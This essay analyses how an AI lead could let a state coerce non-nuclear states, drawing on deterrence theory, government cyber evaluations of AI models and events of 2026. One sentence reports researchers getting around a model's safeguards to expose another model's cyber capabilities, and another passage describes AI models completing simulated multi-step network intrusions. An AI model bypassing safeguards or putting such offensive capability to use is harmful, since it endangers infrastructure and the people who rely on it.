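# Coercion of Non-Nuclear States and the Credibility of Nuclear Guarantees under an AI Lead

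## Deterrence, coercion and states without nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons allow a small, poor state to keep out far stronger ones. The standard example is North Korea, whose population is less than half of South Korea's, 7 percent of that of the United States and 2 percent of China's, and whose economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before 1945, such a country was nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power had committed to defend it. The political scientist James Fearon (2025) argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that North Korea no longer needs such an ally to prevent an invasion, because it could respond to one by destroying cities. The thousands of extra warheads in the American arsenal do not change this, nor have they helped Washington make the Kim government give up its weapons program. Secretary of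 State Marco Rubio similarly said in November 2026 that Kim Jong Un wants nuclear weapons for the survival of his regime and not for territorial expansion, as the journalist Jooheon Kim (2026) reported in *Rubio says Kim Jong Un wants nukes for regime survival*.

At the start of 2026, Iran had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally pledged to defend it. In the war that year, American forces struck roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. The two countries killed many senior Iranian figures, using exceptionally good intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. Neither attacker risked Iranian nuclear retaliation. Yet Iran's governmental structure survived, as the defense analyst Bruce Bennett points out in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat* (2026). He doubts that the United States could bring down North Korea's government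 when it could not bring down Iran's. American intelligence on the North Korean leadership will almost certainly never be as good, and a 2022 North Korean law provides for automatic nuclear launch as soon as an attack endangers command and control.

A country without nuclear weapons is open to attack in a way that North Korea is not, but an attacker that can strike it cannot always make it submit. Strategists have different terms for the different things force can do.

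### Brute force, compellence and deterrence

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force, which takes what one wants, from coercion, which makes someone hand it over. Brute force works if the attacker is strong enough, whatever the defender wants. Coercion depends on the victim's choices. The coercer threatens pain and offers to withhold it in return for obedience, so the victim must believe both the threat and the offer. Schelling illustrates the difference with Genghis Khan, who at first used brute force, killing the people he defeated because he thought they would always be a danger to him. Later he turned to coercion, driving captives, including women and children, ahead of his army to discourage defenders from resisting, since anyone who resisted would kill the captives first.

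Brute force can achieve only what needs no cooperation from the victim. In another of Schelling's examples, a policeman can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the policeman needs a hold that hurts until the man uses his own legs. The same goes for a conqueror who wants a country's factories to run and its officials to turn up for work. Schelling also noticed an asymmetry that became central to nuclear strategy. Opposing armies can cancel each other's strength, and they cannot both overcome each other, but two countries can both be hurt terribly because one side's suffering does not reduce the other's. Nuclear weapons make this asymmetry extreme, because a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.

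Coercion takes two forms, deterrence and compellence. Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from starting something. Compellence, a term Schelling introduced in "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, uses a threat or limited force to make someone act, for example by withdrawing, disarming, handing over a province or changing a policy. A driver who parks across a road deters oncoming drivers, because they will collide with his car only if they keep going. A driver who wants the parked car moved has to accelerate toward it and make it believable that he will not brake.

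Compellence is usually harder than deterrence, for reasons Schelling set out. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, and the threatener often has to begin carrying it out before anyone takes it seriously. A demand to withdraw is also less clear than a demand to stop, because it leaves open how far to go. The victim also needs some assurance that giving way will end the matter, and a government that has just extorted territory will struggle to promise credibly that it won't demand more.

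Compellence does not always involve shooting. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which France meant to annex, and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it left. The army depended completely on those supplies, and Schelling writes that the message "brought results." A state can make the same kind of compellent threat if it provides something another state cannot do without, whether or not it has superior firepower.

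### Second-strike capability, and deterrence on behalf of others

A nuclear arsenal deters reliably only if an enemy cannot destroy it first, so the number of warheads matters less than whether some would survive. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are the usual example, because an attacker would have to find and sink all of them at nearly the same moment. At the start of 2026, nine states held about 12,187 nuclear weapons, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and potentially available for use, according to *World nuclear forces*, an annual survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The United States and Russia own almost 86 percent of them, and the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea own the rest.

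North Korea is a less certain case than the opening comparison makes it look. It is thought to keep all its warheads in central storage, according to the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026*, a yearly study by Norwegian People's Aid, an aid organization that supports the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Central storage gives an attacker fewer places to hit, and Fearon's claim about North Korean security applies only if the weapons are placed so that a reasonable number would survive. Still, an attacker who expected to destroy most of the warheads would risk losing a city to the rest, and as of 2026 nobody has tried to destroy them.

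Secure nuclear arsenals do not end conflict between the states that own them. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid the side with the larger army. This helps a government fighting for its own survival more than one deciding whether to run the same risks for another state.

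Direct deterrence means preventing an attack on oneself by threatening retaliation. Extended deterrence means preventing an attack on an ally by threatening to fight on the ally's behalf, if necessary with nuclear weapons. The promise behind extended deterrence is called a nuclear guarantee, or nuclear umbrella. A protector is a nuclear-armed state that has made this promise, or that others expect to act as if it had. A guarantee's credibility is how likely an observer thinks it is that the protector would carry it out. Schelling wrote that no one doubts American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. The French had doubts because defending France could lead to the destruction of American cities.

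### Three groups of non-nuclear states

A non-nuclear state is one with no nuclear weapons under its own control. This definition includes Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Türkiye, which host American nuclear bombs, and Belarus, where Russia has stationed nuclear weapons. Norwegian People's Aid counts 197 states: the 193 members of the United Nations, its two observers (the Holy See and Palestine), and the Cook Islands and Niue. Nine have nuclear weapons, which leaves 188 non-nuclear states.

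Thirty-three states without nuclear weapons are protected by an ally's nuclear guarantee. Of these, 29 are members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which has three other members with their own arsenals. Australia, Japan and South Korea have bilateral arrangements with the United States, and Belarus has one with Russia. The count does not change when a state that is already covered gains another protector. For example, President Emmanuel Macron offered in March 2026 to extend French nuclear protection to several European countries, including Germany and Poland, that were already in NATO.

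**Partners without a binding guarantee.** Taiwan and Ukraine are the most important states in this group. Each receives weapons and other help from the United States and has reason to hope for more in an emergency, but no nuclear power has committed itself to fight for either. The United States deliberately leaves open what it would do about Taiwan. Norwegian People's Aid counts Ukraine among the 155 states that rely only on non-nuclear means for their defense. Its full list of 197 omits Taiwan, which fits none of the categories used to compile it. The group has no exact size because membership depends on what other governments expect a protector to do.

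Most of the 155 states have no protector, including nearly all of Africa and much of Latin America and Asia. Others among the 155 have an ally obliged to help them with conventional forces but no recognized nuclear guarantee. The Philippines has a mutual defense treaty with the United States and has also joined the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. Kazakhstan has joined that treaty too, and it belongs to a Russian-led alliance. A senior Russian official said in 2024 that all the alliance's members are under Russia's nuclear umbrella, but Norwegian People's Aid counts only Belarus as relying on Russian nuclear weapons.

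Nuclear powers also give security assurances, which are weaker promises made to many more states. In a positive assurance, a nuclear power promises to help a non-nuclear state that suffers a nuclear attack or the threat of one. In a negative assurance, it promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. China issued both in April 1995. The United States has attached conditions to its negative assurance. In 2010, President Obama tied it to a country's compliance with its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons.

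A guarantee offers much more protection than an assurance. It covers a conventional invasion and carries the threat that the protector will enter the war and that the war could turn nuclear. The help offered in a positive assurance may amount only to diplomacy, as in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, whose nuclear-aggression clause promised Ukraine only immediate action to seek assistance from the UN Security Council. A negative assurance offers even less protection against a neighbor with stronger conventional forces, which could overrun a non-nuclear state with drones and infantry, or shut down its power grid, without breaking its nuclear promise.

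### Two kinds of AI lead

An AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence large enough to change military, cyber or economic power, and the state that holds it is the AI leader. A better chatbot or a few months' advantage on a benchmark does not qualify unless it produces such a change. Much of the literature frames the subject in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for systems that match or exceed people across most kinds of intellectual work. Fearon expects such systems to improve the targeting of conventional weapons and the penetration of an enemy's military networks, and he thinks their greatest military effect may come from making a state's arms industry far more productive. Turning a discovery into military power also takes factories, training and many organizational decisions, so a research lead does not immediately give a state a military advantage.

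The effect of an AI lead on world politics depends on whether rival nuclear arsenals survive it. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) consider a scenario from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a superintelligent system locates an adversary's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disables them with billions of tiny drones. In this scenario, the leading state would soon be the only nuclear power. It could demand tribute or annex large parts of the globe, and North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, would be no better protected than Iran, which has none.

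Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether a state leading in AI could escape nuclear retaliation. Nuclear weapons are old technology and are not networked, and physics limits how far away a submarine can be usefully detected by sound. Fearon is more skeptical. He argues that the leader would need either a disarming first strike it could trust to work or a nearly perfect defense. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. A threatened state could also add decoys, hide weapons at sea or smuggle small devices into the leader's cities. Fearon's argument allows that a disarming strike might succeed, but a government would have to risk its cities on a forecast with no track record, and better AI does not provide the missing real-world tests. The argument is strongest when the threatened state has large, dispersed forces and weaker when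 it has a small arsenal in a few storage sites.

Damage limitation is an intermediate possibility, in which the leader could reduce the harm from an enemy's retaliation but not eliminate it. Fearon accepts that AI might shift the odds in this way, at least until the other side adapts. Even a partial gain could affect how much a protector would risk for an ally.

An AI lead would pose a particular problem for non-nuclear states if rival nuclear arsenals survived. Nuclear-armed states would remain fairly safe from conquest, while countries without the bomb would face a much stronger opponent without gaining any new protection. If the lead disarmed everyone instead, nuclear and non-nuclear states would be equally exposed. The ability to subdue other states without disabling any rival's nuclear arsenal can be called subnuclear dominance, and the first question is how far it could go. Bombing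 a country, occupying it and getting its people to cooperate are different tasks, and an AI lead might make bombing far easier while helping much less with getting cooperation.

The second question concerns the 33 states under a nuclear guarantee. Goldstein and Salib consider a United States that has lost the race for AGI but kept its nuclear forces. They conclude that it could probably still deter an invasion of American territory, but that it would be unlikely to be able to credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Japan and Poland fall between those two cases. They are not American territory, but the United States has promised by treaty to defend them, and the question is whether an AI leader, and the allies themselves, would still believe that promise. Some allies were already considering alternatives before any such lead existed. Norwegian People's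 Aid found that discussion of acquiring nuclear weapons intensified in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea during 2025 and early 2026.

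## Why an AI lead would expose non-nuclear states first

An AI advantage too small to threaten a nuclear arsenal could still be large enough to decide a war against a country that has no nuclear weapons. The argument has four premises:

1. A secure nuclear arsenal limits what other states can force on its owner.
2. That limit protects the owner's vital interests, and other countries benefit only if the owner chooses to run risks for them.
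3. A non-nuclear state has no such limit of its own.
4. A large AI lead can become military, cyber and economic superiority.

If all four claims are true, an AI lead would endanger non-nuclear states first, because a smaller lead would be enough. The claim that AI can produce superiority is the most uncertain. Much of the disagreement is about how long that would take and whether AI would help attackers or defenders.

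### What a nuclear arsenal protects

Fearon compares nuclear crises to auctions in which the weaker side can keep bidding, which explains why this protection is both strong and narrow. Suppose an AI leader destroyed a nuclear-armed rival's army in a week and advanced on its capital. The losing government would still have its missiles, and Fearon writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that it could raise the risk of nuclear escalation, or use a few weapons and keep others in reserve. The leader would have to decide whether the capital was worth one or more of its own cities, and better drones would not make that decision easier. Fearon concludes that AGI would not significantly improve a state's ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed opponent.

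Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, take a similar view. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Winter-Levy said that contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves." This limits coercion, because a demand concerning a nuclear state's territory or its government's survival risks escalation. Winter-Levy estimates that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage has given Washington much influence over what the Russian and North Korean governments care about most.

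The protection that nuclear weapons give is narrow because the risk a state will run depends on how much it cares about what is in dispute. Fearon accepts that a state with better weapons might take "nonvital, marginal territory" even from a nuclear opponent. A nuclear power sometimes cares enough about a place outside its borders to risk war over it, and Fearon's examples of such disputes include Berlin, Cuba and Taiwan. But the people who live in such a place cannot make that choice for the nuclear power.

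Fearon also concedes that AI would make armed forces better at taking or defending territory against a non-nuclear opponent, but he thinks this would not be very new in the history of military technology compared with the nuclear revolution. That is a reasonable judgment about the security of the United States or China, his main concern, though it is less reassuring for a non-nuclear state that might lose territory.

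Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the term "subnuclear dominance" for this kind of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They distinguish it from a "strategic monopoly," in which one state has escaped nuclear retaliation and can do as it likes with its rivals. They suggest that subnuclear dominance could come from, for example, a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure suddenly and comprehensively, new devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or next-generation drones. They do not estimate how likely any of these is or say which adversaries the dominant state could subdue. If Fearon is right about nuclear-armed states, most of those adversaries would be states without nuclear weapons.

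Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, doubts that nuclear arsenals will stay secure. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then afford enough radar satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, and tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. If it built them, nuclear-armed states would be exposed too. Non-nuclear states would probably still be exposed earlier, because an attacker needs none of these systems to fight a country that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

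### How an AI leader could use its advantage

To hit a target, an armed force has to collect images and signals, pick out the target, assign a weapon to it and check whether the strike worked. Winter-Levy says that the United States already collects more intelligence data than human analysts can digest, so software that sorts it could speed up the sequence. Cheap autonomous drones would let the force attack more of the targets it finds.

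An air campaign against a non-nuclear state, unlike a disarming strike on a nuclear power, does not have to succeed all at once. If the attacker's software misses a tenth of the air-defense radars on the first night, its engineers can correct the software and the attacker can look again on the second night. The problem Fearon raises about untested systems therefore gives little protection to a country without nuclear weapons. The attacker could use such a campaign as brute force, to destroy an army and open the way for troops to seize land, or for compellence, to make a government withdraw from a disputed area before it loses the forces stationed there.

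During an invasion, an attacker could use cyberattacks to break into the networks that carry the defender's orders and targeting data, leaving the defender's units with no instructions or false ones. Fearon thinks that a state able to do this while removing every enemy intrusion from its own systems could gain a great deal in conventional war, at least in the short run, but he does not know whether that is realistic. If both sides could penetrate each other's networks, he expects this to favor peace slightly, because neither could be confident that a complex operation would work.

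An attack on a power grid or banking system could also coerce a government without an invasion. The attacker can offer to restore service once the government complies, for example by canceling an arms purchase. AI models can already carry out long intrusions in tests. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable American models completed 28.5 steps on average. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result falls far short of showing that a model could black out a country. A real victim would also start cutting off the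 attacker's access as soon as it noticed the attack.

Pimpale bases his forecast on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralizing it. A defender cannot keep up if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but could if AI weapons research cut the interceptor's price to $100,000. Pimpale applies this to nuclear forces, but it works the same way for a non-nuclear state whose air defenses face cheaper missiles and drones every year. Such a state might decide that it cannot afford to compete, and accept limits on its armed forces or foreign policy without a war.

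A tenfold saving looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration take another 21 or 22 percent. If AI made all of that free, production and materials would still cost 31 to 51 percent of current spending, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from the factory and from suppliers. Pimpale expects suppliers' prices to fall as well. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Even a threefold saving would be a serious problem for an opponent without a similar one.

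**Denial of AI and chips.** An AI leader can also threaten to cut off other countries' access to AI and chips. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on access to advanced chips once AI agents can do the work of a skilled labor force. A country that ran its banks and ministries on foreign models would then depend on the supplier much as de Gaulle's army depended on American supplies in 1945. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same volume as Fearon, proposes enforcing safety standards by attaching conditions to the sale of new chips, chip-design tools and large-scale cloud computing, stopping exports, or switching off hardware remotely. A government could use the same measures to enforce other demands.

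Fortune (2026) reported that the United States temporarily placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed Mythos's cyber capabilities. The controls were a response to a security problem, not a demand on a foreign government, but a government could use the same power to make demands, including on its allies. Denying access to AI models works slowly, and the target can look for another supplier. It might persuade a government to stop buying a rival's equipment, but it would be unlikely to make one give up territory.

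### From a research lead to a fielded force

Fearon expects a delay between an AI-generated idea, such as a way to make drone swarms extremely effective, and its use in war. The people who decide how to build and use the weapon have conflicting interests and know things they do not share, and he sees no reason to think AI could remove these problems. He thinks success would depend more on the quality of a country's government and society than on its AI.

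Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, expects similar delays. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that militaries and economies would then need more than a few years to integrate it. He adds that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first, expecting to make better use of it. Military use of AI already seems to lag behind its capabilities. *Red Lines*, a 2026 study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese models could support intelligence analysis and operational planning. But energy demands and slow response times had kept the Chinese military from deploying them widely, according to a summary by the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

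A delay gives the target time to prepare, but it would help a nuclear state more than a non-nuclear one. Lalwani mentions netting over roads and decoy vehicles as cheap ways for a nuclear power to hide its mobile missiles, and such measures succeed if they leave an attacker unsure of destroying every missile. A non-nuclear state can use nets and decoys too, but it would have to protect more than a handful of launchers, because it needs enough of its army able to fight to stop an invasion.

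Fearon also guesses that AI would favor defenders on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground, and better surveillance and more accurate fire would make that more dangerous. Defenders might also have far more sophisticated mines. But this guess is about a world in which more than one state has AGI. If only the attacker has better sensors and weapons, it can find the defenders in their trenches and hit the reinforcements on the roads behind them.

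### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Something like this happened in Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan's recognized borders that ethnic Armenians had controlled since a war in the early 1990s. Neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan has nuclear weapons. Azerbaijan attacked on September 27, 2020, with Turkish armed drones and Israeli loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. It also sent old, uncrewed An-2 biplanes toward the Armenian lines so that air-defense units would reveal their positions. Once Azerbaijan had destroyed many of the air defenses, its drones attacked tanks, artillery and supply trucks. The Armenians held prepared positions in the mountains, but they had few weapons that worked well against small drones.

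Azerbaijani infantry captured the hilltop town of Shusha in early November, and Russia brokered a ceasefire that took effect on November 10. The ceasefire required Armenia to give up three districts that Armenian forces still largely held, so Azerbaijan won some land by fighting and some by compellence. Armenia had a defense treaty with nuclear-armed Russia, but Moscow said the treaty did not cover fighting outside Armenia's territory. Azerbaijan seized the rest of the region in September 2023, and more than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, fled.

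Fearon says only that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan win, which seems right, because Azerbaijan also had more than three times Armenia's population and had spent years of oil revenue on its forces. Even so, by its own count it lost about 2,900 soldiers in 2020. Human operators controlled the drones, so the war is evidence about AI only by analogy. But it shows how an attacker can use a fairly modest technical advantage to take territory when the defender has no countermeasure ready and no nuclear power is willing to intervene.

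Fearon's other example is Ukraine, which used drones to hold back Russian advances. Russia also had many drones, and the outcome is closer to what he expects when both sides have the technology. A non-nuclear state's chances against an AI leader may therefore depend heavily on how quickly it can get comparable tools. Its advantage on the ground would not stop a cyberattack or a cutoff of chips. An attacker that took a whole country, instead of a small region whose people fled, would still have to govern it.

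### How large the lead was in late 2026

American developers have built every frontier AI model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven months is worth roughly eight points, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

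Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall in the same range. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. *Red Lines* gives three to 12 months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months, partly because of export controls.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July, made the lead look much smaller. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI," according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Percentage measures also suggest a narrow gap. Bloomberg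 Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October.

A small gap in overall scores can hide a large one on difficult tasks. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat every American model on a test of website coding but solved only about 39 percent of the problems in the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, where some American models solved close to 90 percent. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI also asked models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of takeover, while the best models achieved it for 20 of the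 41 flaws on average. Cyber capability matters more for coercion than website design does, so the American lead may be larger in the skills relevant to coercion than overall scores suggest.

Even so, a lead of several months on tests does not by itself change military or economic power, and neither country is yet an AI leader over the other in the sense used here. Both are much further ahead of most non-nuclear states, which do not build comparable models. Those states can still get good ones. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numerical values that make up the model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) explains that this lets governments customize the model and run it on their own systems. A country that Washington had cut off could use it, provided it had enough chips to run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. To defend itself, it would also need drones,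 missiles and people trained to use them.

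## What limits the domination of a non-nuclear state

A state with an AI lead could destroy another country's army and still be far from controlling the country. Domination involves four tasks that discussions of military power often treat as one: defeating an army, extracting a concession from a government, replacing the government, and ruling the population. Superior technology helps most with the first, while the other three depend much more on what people in the target country decide to do.

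The Kuwait crisis shows that a state strong enough to win a war may still fail to gain concessions by threatening one. In 1990 the United States and its allies demanded that Iraq withdraw its army from Kuwait. Saddam Hussein refused, and the coalition then drove his troops out in six weeks of combat. Todd Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* treats this as a failed threat followed by a successful military operation.

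### Nuclear threats against states that cannot retaliate

A nuclear-armed AI leader could also threaten to destroy a non-nuclear state's cities. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argue in their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* that such threats are of little use for compellence, even when the target cannot hit back. In the chapter *Standoffs*, they study 210 compellent threats of military force made between 1918 and 2001. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger used no force. Their statistical model, which controls for the conventional military balance and the stakes, predicts that threats against non-nuclear targets succeed 24 percent of the time when the challenger has nuclear weapons and 40 percent of the time when it does not. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude only that nuclear weapons give the challenger no advantage, not that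 they make threats fail.

One limit is that nuclear weapons are bad at getting what coercers usually want. A state that demands a province or the release of hostages wants them intact. In 2001 the United States demanded that Afghanistan hand over Osama bin Laden, and a nuclear attack on a poor, rural country would not have helped to find him. Where nuclear weapons could achieve the coercer's aim, conventional forces usually could too.

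The coercer also has too little at stake to make a nuclear threat credible. North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, and Cambodia seized the merchant ship *Mayaguez* in 1975. The United States badly wanted the crews back, but neither seizure endangered it, and North Korea and Cambodia could see that. The coercer's survival was not in question in any of the failed threats by nuclear powers, while the target is defending something it already has. George Perkovich (2017), reviewing the book in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, cites psychological research showing that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

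Using a nuclear weapon for such a purpose would also have serious political consequences. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarizes the argument that a "nuclear taboo" prohibits nuclear use in practice, though no law enforces it. A state that broke the taboo might face sanctions or military retaliation, and other countries might unite against it. Its leaders might also object on moral grounds. Perkovich considers the expected international consequences the most important of the obstacles that Sechser and Fuhrmann identify. A large AI lead could weaken this restraint, because a state whose technology everyone needed would have less to fear from sanctions. But such a state would also have less reason to use nuclear weapons, since its conventional weapons could achieve most of the same ends.

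A serious objection is that the most effective threats may never appear in the data, because a government that gives way before its powerful neighbor demands anything leaves no episode to count. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011), which introduced the dataset, deliberately leaves out implied demands. Sechser thinks the omission matters less for compellence than for deterrence, because it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action. His result with Fuhrmann also held in a model that estimates both whether a state will make a threat and whether the threat will work, but that model can't detect a concession made quietly to prevent a threat.

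States do give in to unspoken pressure, which the dataset does not record, but much of that pressure may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Finland, for example, turned down American Marshall Plan aid in 1947 to avoid offending Moscow. The Soviet Union did not test a nuclear weapon until 1949, so its army and long border with Finland are enough to explain the decision.

Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that states can often back out of a dispute before it becomes a crisis, and that those that stay in tend to be well matched in commitment and capability. Nobody can predict who will win such a crisis, and a low success rate for nuclear threats is weak evidence of how much the weapons would frighten an average country.

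### Goliath's Curse

An AI leader would probably rely on conventional and cyber threats, which avoid some of these problems. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that a compellent threat is more likely to work if the challenger can seize what it wants by force and carrying out the threat would do it little harm. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition, but a fleet of cheap, accurate drones backed by ground troops might meet both.

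Yet conventional superiority has a poor record too. In Sechser's 2011 article, challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target got full compliance in 59 of 163 episodes (36 percent), compared with 28 of 47 (60 percent) for those that spent less. Success is defined more loosely here than in the 2017 book, because full compliance counts even if the challenger used some force along the way.

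Sechser calls the underlying problem "Goliath's Curse," the title of his 2010 article. A weak state that gives in to a strong one gains a reputation for giving in, which invites more demands. A strong state that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return, but Sechser argues that strong states tend to underestimate how much their targets worry about future demands, and so offer too little.

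An example with invented numbers shows how this can cause a war. Suppose a disputed province is worth 100 points to the target, and a war would do the target 10 points of damage and leave it a 20 percent chance of keeping the province. Fighting is then worth 20 − 10 = 10 points, so the target should be willing to give up as much as 90 points' worth of the province. If giving in would also invite later demands that take 30 points from it, it will give up at most 60. A challenger that overlooks those 30 points and demands 80 will have to fight, although a demand below 60 would have succeeded.

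Sechser's historical case is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack, and demanded a naval base at Hankö, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border on the Karelian isthmus. His negotiators tried to find out how much the Finns would concede, at one point asking about islands on a map one by one. But Stalin expected an easy victory and moved little from his original terms, which the Finns refused. Perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war that followed, and Finland lost more territory than Stalin had first demanded.

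The spending figures are weaker evidence than the Finnish case might suggest, because they come from a simple comparison that does not control for other differences between the episodes. Weak states may threaten stronger ones only when they have an unusually good chance of success, which would raise their success rate even if strength were an advantage. Sechser himself says such comparisons are no substitute for a fuller analysis.

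Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, accept that fear of later demands causes resistance, but argue that a weak state may resist without hoping that a tough reputation will protect it. It may expect the strong state to make more demands whether or not it gives in, and so see nothing to gain from giving in. They surveyed Americans about an imaginary dispute with China, varying China's power and its past restraint. Respondents found a more powerful China's threats more believable but its promises to stop less so. A reputation for restraint made the promises more believable. The respondents lived in a nuclear superpower, so their answers are only a rough guide to how a small country's cabinet would behave.

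An AI lead could make this problem worse. In the example above, suppose AI cuts the target's chance of keeping the province from 20 percent to 5. Fighting is now worth 5 − 10 = −5 points, and if the target still expects to lose 30 points to later demands, it will give up as much as 75 now. But an attacker that can win so easily is also more likely to make further demands. If the expected loss from those demands doubles to 60, the target will give up only 45, less than before the attacker's advantage grew. A larger lead therefore makes coercion easier only if the target's fear of defeat grows faster than its fear of later demands. Whether an AI leader could credibly promise restraint is a separate problem.

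Better intelligence might help the leading state choose a demand that the target would accept. AI could sort intercepted messages and estimate how the target's cabinet would vote. But governments in a crisis often have not decided how far they will go, and officials who know someone is listening have reason to sound more determined than they are.

### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

The United States used force against two non-nuclear states in 2026, with different political results. In January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to the United States. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president and began cooperating with Washington. By July, Time had published a profile titled *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy* (2026). In early September, she appeared with the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, and thanked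 President Trump for an energy agreement (Sofía Nederr, *Delcy Rodríguez agradece a Trump acuerdo energético*).

The United States has tried to make these gains last. Wright said the agreements did not depend on who governed Venezuela (Yakary Prado, *Wright sobre Venezuela*, 2026). A Pentagon office holds 35 percent of the largest oil venture. White House officials warned the opposition leader María Corina Machado not to disturb the deals, according to The Rio Times' *US Warns Venezuela Opposition on Oil Deals* (December 2026).

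Force removed Venezuela's ruler and secured oil without an occupation, but did not bring a new system of government. Trump said in July that the country was "not quite ready yet" for elections, as Hannah Aguilar (2026) reported in *Trump Praises Delcy Rodríguez's Leadership and Questions Venezuela's Election Readiness*. Marta Rey Maté (2026) reported in *Sin elecciones a la vista* that there were still none in sight in mid-September. Trump was not pressing for a quick vote, so the lack of one does not show that coercion failed.

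Venezuela is strong evidence that weak governments do not always resist. It also fits Sechser's argument that a challenger can overcome resistance by offering something in return. Rodríguez gave Washington access to oil and kept her office. Venezuelans who had worked for Maduro continued to run the country's ministries and police its streets, so American officials did not have to.

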